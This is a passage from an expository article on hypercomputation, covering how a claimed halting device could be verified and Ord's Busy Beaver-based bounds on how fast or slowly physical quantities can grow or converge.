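Even a clear pattern could have a computable explanation, because every finite list of data is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones. Suppose physicists measured a constant of nature to 200 binary digits and found that digit n was 1 if the nth pair of program and input halts and 0 if it doesn't. The odds against a coincidence would be 2²⁰⁰ to 1. One explanation would be an uncomputable law that extends this pattern to every digit. Another would be a computable law that digit n is 1 only if the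 nth pair halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Only a program that halts after more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps could distinguish the two laws, and there would always be another computable law with a higher limit.

A halting device raises the same difficulty. If it wrongly reports that a program runs forever, anyone who runs the program for long enough will catch the error. But if it wrongly reports that a program halts, only a proof that the program never stops can expose the error, because a program that is still running might halt later. Even a million correct answers wouldn't show that the device outdoes a Turing machine, since an ordinary program could look up the same answers in a table. *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* makes this point with an imaginary unveiling of the first hypercomputer, whose audience sees only a finite number of outputs.

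Ord replied to Davis that finite outputs can't be the real problem, because ordinary computers give us only finite outputs too. No finite test shows that a pocket calculator would add every pair of numbers correctly. We trust it because we can follow its steps by hand, which nobody could do for a hypercomputer. The philosopher Neil Tennant, whom Chow (2004) quotes, argued that if nobody can know whether a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter. Chow wouldn't go that far, and Davis accepted that such machines could exist unrecognized, although they would then be less useful.

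A good track record would still be some evidence. In 1980, someone could have given the device a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The answer "runs forever" would have been impressive, because nobody could prove it correct until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. Many such successes would show that the device was remarkably good at mathematics, but it might only be running a very clever ordinary program. The best evidence would combine the track record with a well-tested physical theory that explains why the device gives the right answer in every case. Physicists accept other universal claims on similar grounds, although no finite set of experiments proves them.

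### Ord's limits on growth

In *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, Ord (2024) assumes that no physical process can compute an uncomputable function, and from this derives limits on how quickly or slowly anything measurable can change.

The limits come from the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one before. BB eventually exceeds every computable function. If a computable function f(n) stayed above BB(n), a program could run any n-state machine for f(n) steps and conclude that a machine still running would never halt.

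The same reasoning applies to physical quantities. If a light switched on and off at ever longer intervals, with the nth interval longer than BB(n) seconds from some n onward, someone who timed the intervals could use them to answer halting questions. The light would not need fast-moving parts or unlimited power, and a missed switch would do no harm because it would only make an interval longer. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, such a light can't exist.

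Ord uses the inverse of BB for slow processes and calls it the Sleepy Sloth function, SS(n). It is the largest k for which BB(k) is at most n, so it is still only 4 when n is 47,176,869. His four bounds are:

| | Growth toward infinity | Approach to a finite limit without reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than | BB(n) | 1/BB(n) |
| No slower than | SS(n) | 1/SS(n) |

In each case, a quantity breaks the bound only if it stays beyond it from some point on. For example, the number of times the imaginary light has switched would grow more slowly than SS. The bounds apply only to quantities that someone can measure directly. The longest time that a physical computer can run on a program of length n before halting grows like BB, but nobody can read that number off the machine. For the same reason, the argument about convergence needs a known limit. The approximations to χ described earlier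 converge more slowly than any computable bound allows, but they don't solve the halting problem, because nobody can measure how much error remains.

Chance doesn't get around the growth limit either, at least if the probabilities are computable, because Levin's theorem about coin-tossing machines shows that intervals like those of Ord's light have probability zero.

No experiment can test the bounds directly, because any finite record can be continued in a way that obeys them. With intervals of exactly BB(n) seconds, the light would switch four times within two and a half minutes and a fifth time about 18 months later. The sixth interval would outlast any experimenter. Ord admits that the bounds are too loose to restrict anything people want to do or expect to observe. If only finitely many states are possible in the part of the universe that we can affect, no measurable quantity grows forever,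 and the bounds add very little to that restriction.

He nevertheless conjectures that the bounds are laws of nature. If hypercomputation turns out to be possible, he expects similar laws to hold with a faster-growing function in place of BB, because a machine with a halting device has its own Busy Beaver function. As with a halting device, the best evidence against the bounds would be a well-tested theory predicting a process that breaks them.
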